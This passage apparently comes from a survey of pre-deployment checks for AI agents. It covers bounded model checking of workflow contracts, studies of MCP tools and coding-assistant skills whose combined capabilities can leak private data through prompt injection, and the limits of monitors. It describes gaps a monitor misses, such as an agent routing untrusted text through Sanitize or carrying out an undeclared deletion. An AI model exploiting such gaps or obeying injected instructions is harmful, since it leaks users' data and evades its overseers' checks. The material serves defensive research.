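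Each step in this format has a declared contract for its inputs and outputs. The search assumes a step can return any value its contract allows, or any value of the right type if the contract doesn't restrict it. It uses *bounded model checking*, which turns the question "can a run of at most k steps reach this branch?" into a logical formula. It then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that reaches the branch. If a solver shows there are none, the branch is unreachable under the contracts. If the solver stops without an answer, the result is "not proved".

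Shanghooshabad uses this to find branches that can never run, which usually point to a mistake. For example, a workflow may have a branch for a negative bank balance even though the step that calculates the balance never returns a negative number. Engineers could also check whether a branch that should never run, such as a payment without approval, can run.

As with Soteria's postconditions, a contract that guarantees too much is dangerous. If a contract wrongly rules out negative balances, the search marks the branch for overdrawn accounts as unreachable, and an engineer might delete it. Shanghooshabad illustrates the approach with one invented financial workflow, so it is unclear how well the search would work on a large collection of real ones.

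### Tools that are harmless alone but not together

An agent with one tool that reads private files and another that sends messages can leak the files, even though an audit of either tool alone would find no problem. Reading the files may be safe if their contents can't leave the computer, and sending messages may be safe if the agent has nothing private to send.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools for three capabilities that can combine to cause such leaks: bringing in text from outside sources, reading private data, and sending data out. An agent with all three is at risk because outside text could contain instructions that mislead the language model. They first used a language model and human reviewers to select tools by their descriptions, then ran the selected tools. They confirmed at least one of the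 capabilities in 1,062 tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%).

Of these 1,062 tools, 1,043 had only one of the three capabilities, and two had all three. Most of the risk therefore comes from combinations of tools, which depend on what each user has installed. The counts may be too low because the researchers could not recreate the outside services or data that some tools need.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined pairs of *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to coding assistants. Of 1,520 skills from one public registry, 651 passed a check individually, giving 211,575 possible pairs. A program listed each skill's capabilities and flagged a pair if the two lists together contained a forbidden combination, such as reading files and sending data to the network. It flagged 22.25% of the pairs.

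Most of these were false alarms, because the program identified capabilities by matching patterns in the text and code. People reviewed a sample of 200 flagged combinations with help from two language models, and the results implied that about 18% of all flagged combinations were real risks. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. Someone who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which nearly two would be risky on average.

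Checking tools in pairs would also miss a combination in which three tools each have a different one of Zhao and colleagues' capabilities, because no pair has all of them. A check of everything the user has installed would find it.

Whether an agent uses a risky combination depends on its language model. Wang and colleagues explicitly asked several models to carry one out, and the results ranged from full compliance to refusal. In a control test, models complied most often when no skills were installed. A search before deployment can establish which actions the installed tools allow, but it can't predict which of them a language model will choose. A later version of the model may also choose differently.

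### Results nobody listed and effects nobody declared

Agenra's search covers only the tool results that engineers have supplied. For the report example, Shivakumar and colleagues collected the outputs of a small local service, including its error messages, and added a failure of the mail tool. Nobody could list everything a web search or an inbox might return. Engineers can group results by the features that matter to the rules, such as whether a text is confidential, but they may leave out a relevant feature.

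The definition of a bad state can have gaps too. In the report example, the text of the email must come from Sanitize, but nothing restricts what the agent passes to Sanitize. The agent could pass it text from the untrusted source, and the monitor would let the agent send the result to Alice. The search doesn't report this as a violation because the definition of a bad state has the same gap as the rules. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the problem and give an extra rule that fixes it, but their reported results are for the rules without this addition.

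Declared effects matter just as much. In one of their tests, they registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. A search that uses the same declaration would miss the deletion too. The study of MCP servers by Yutao Shi and colleagues suggests that such errors would be common if engineers copied the declarations from tool descriptions.

A careful model of a real application can still differ from it. Shivakumar and colleagues modelled a change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised its agent's allowance of free messages from five to ten. They used Agenra to confirm that the change would not break any existing workflow. When they ran Dyad's own code, its limits matched the model's for successful messages. But Dyad also gives back the allowance when a message fails and renews it after a set time, and the model does neither.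 In the model, an agent that has used its ten messages can never send another, so a search would miss anything that goes wrong after the allowance renews.
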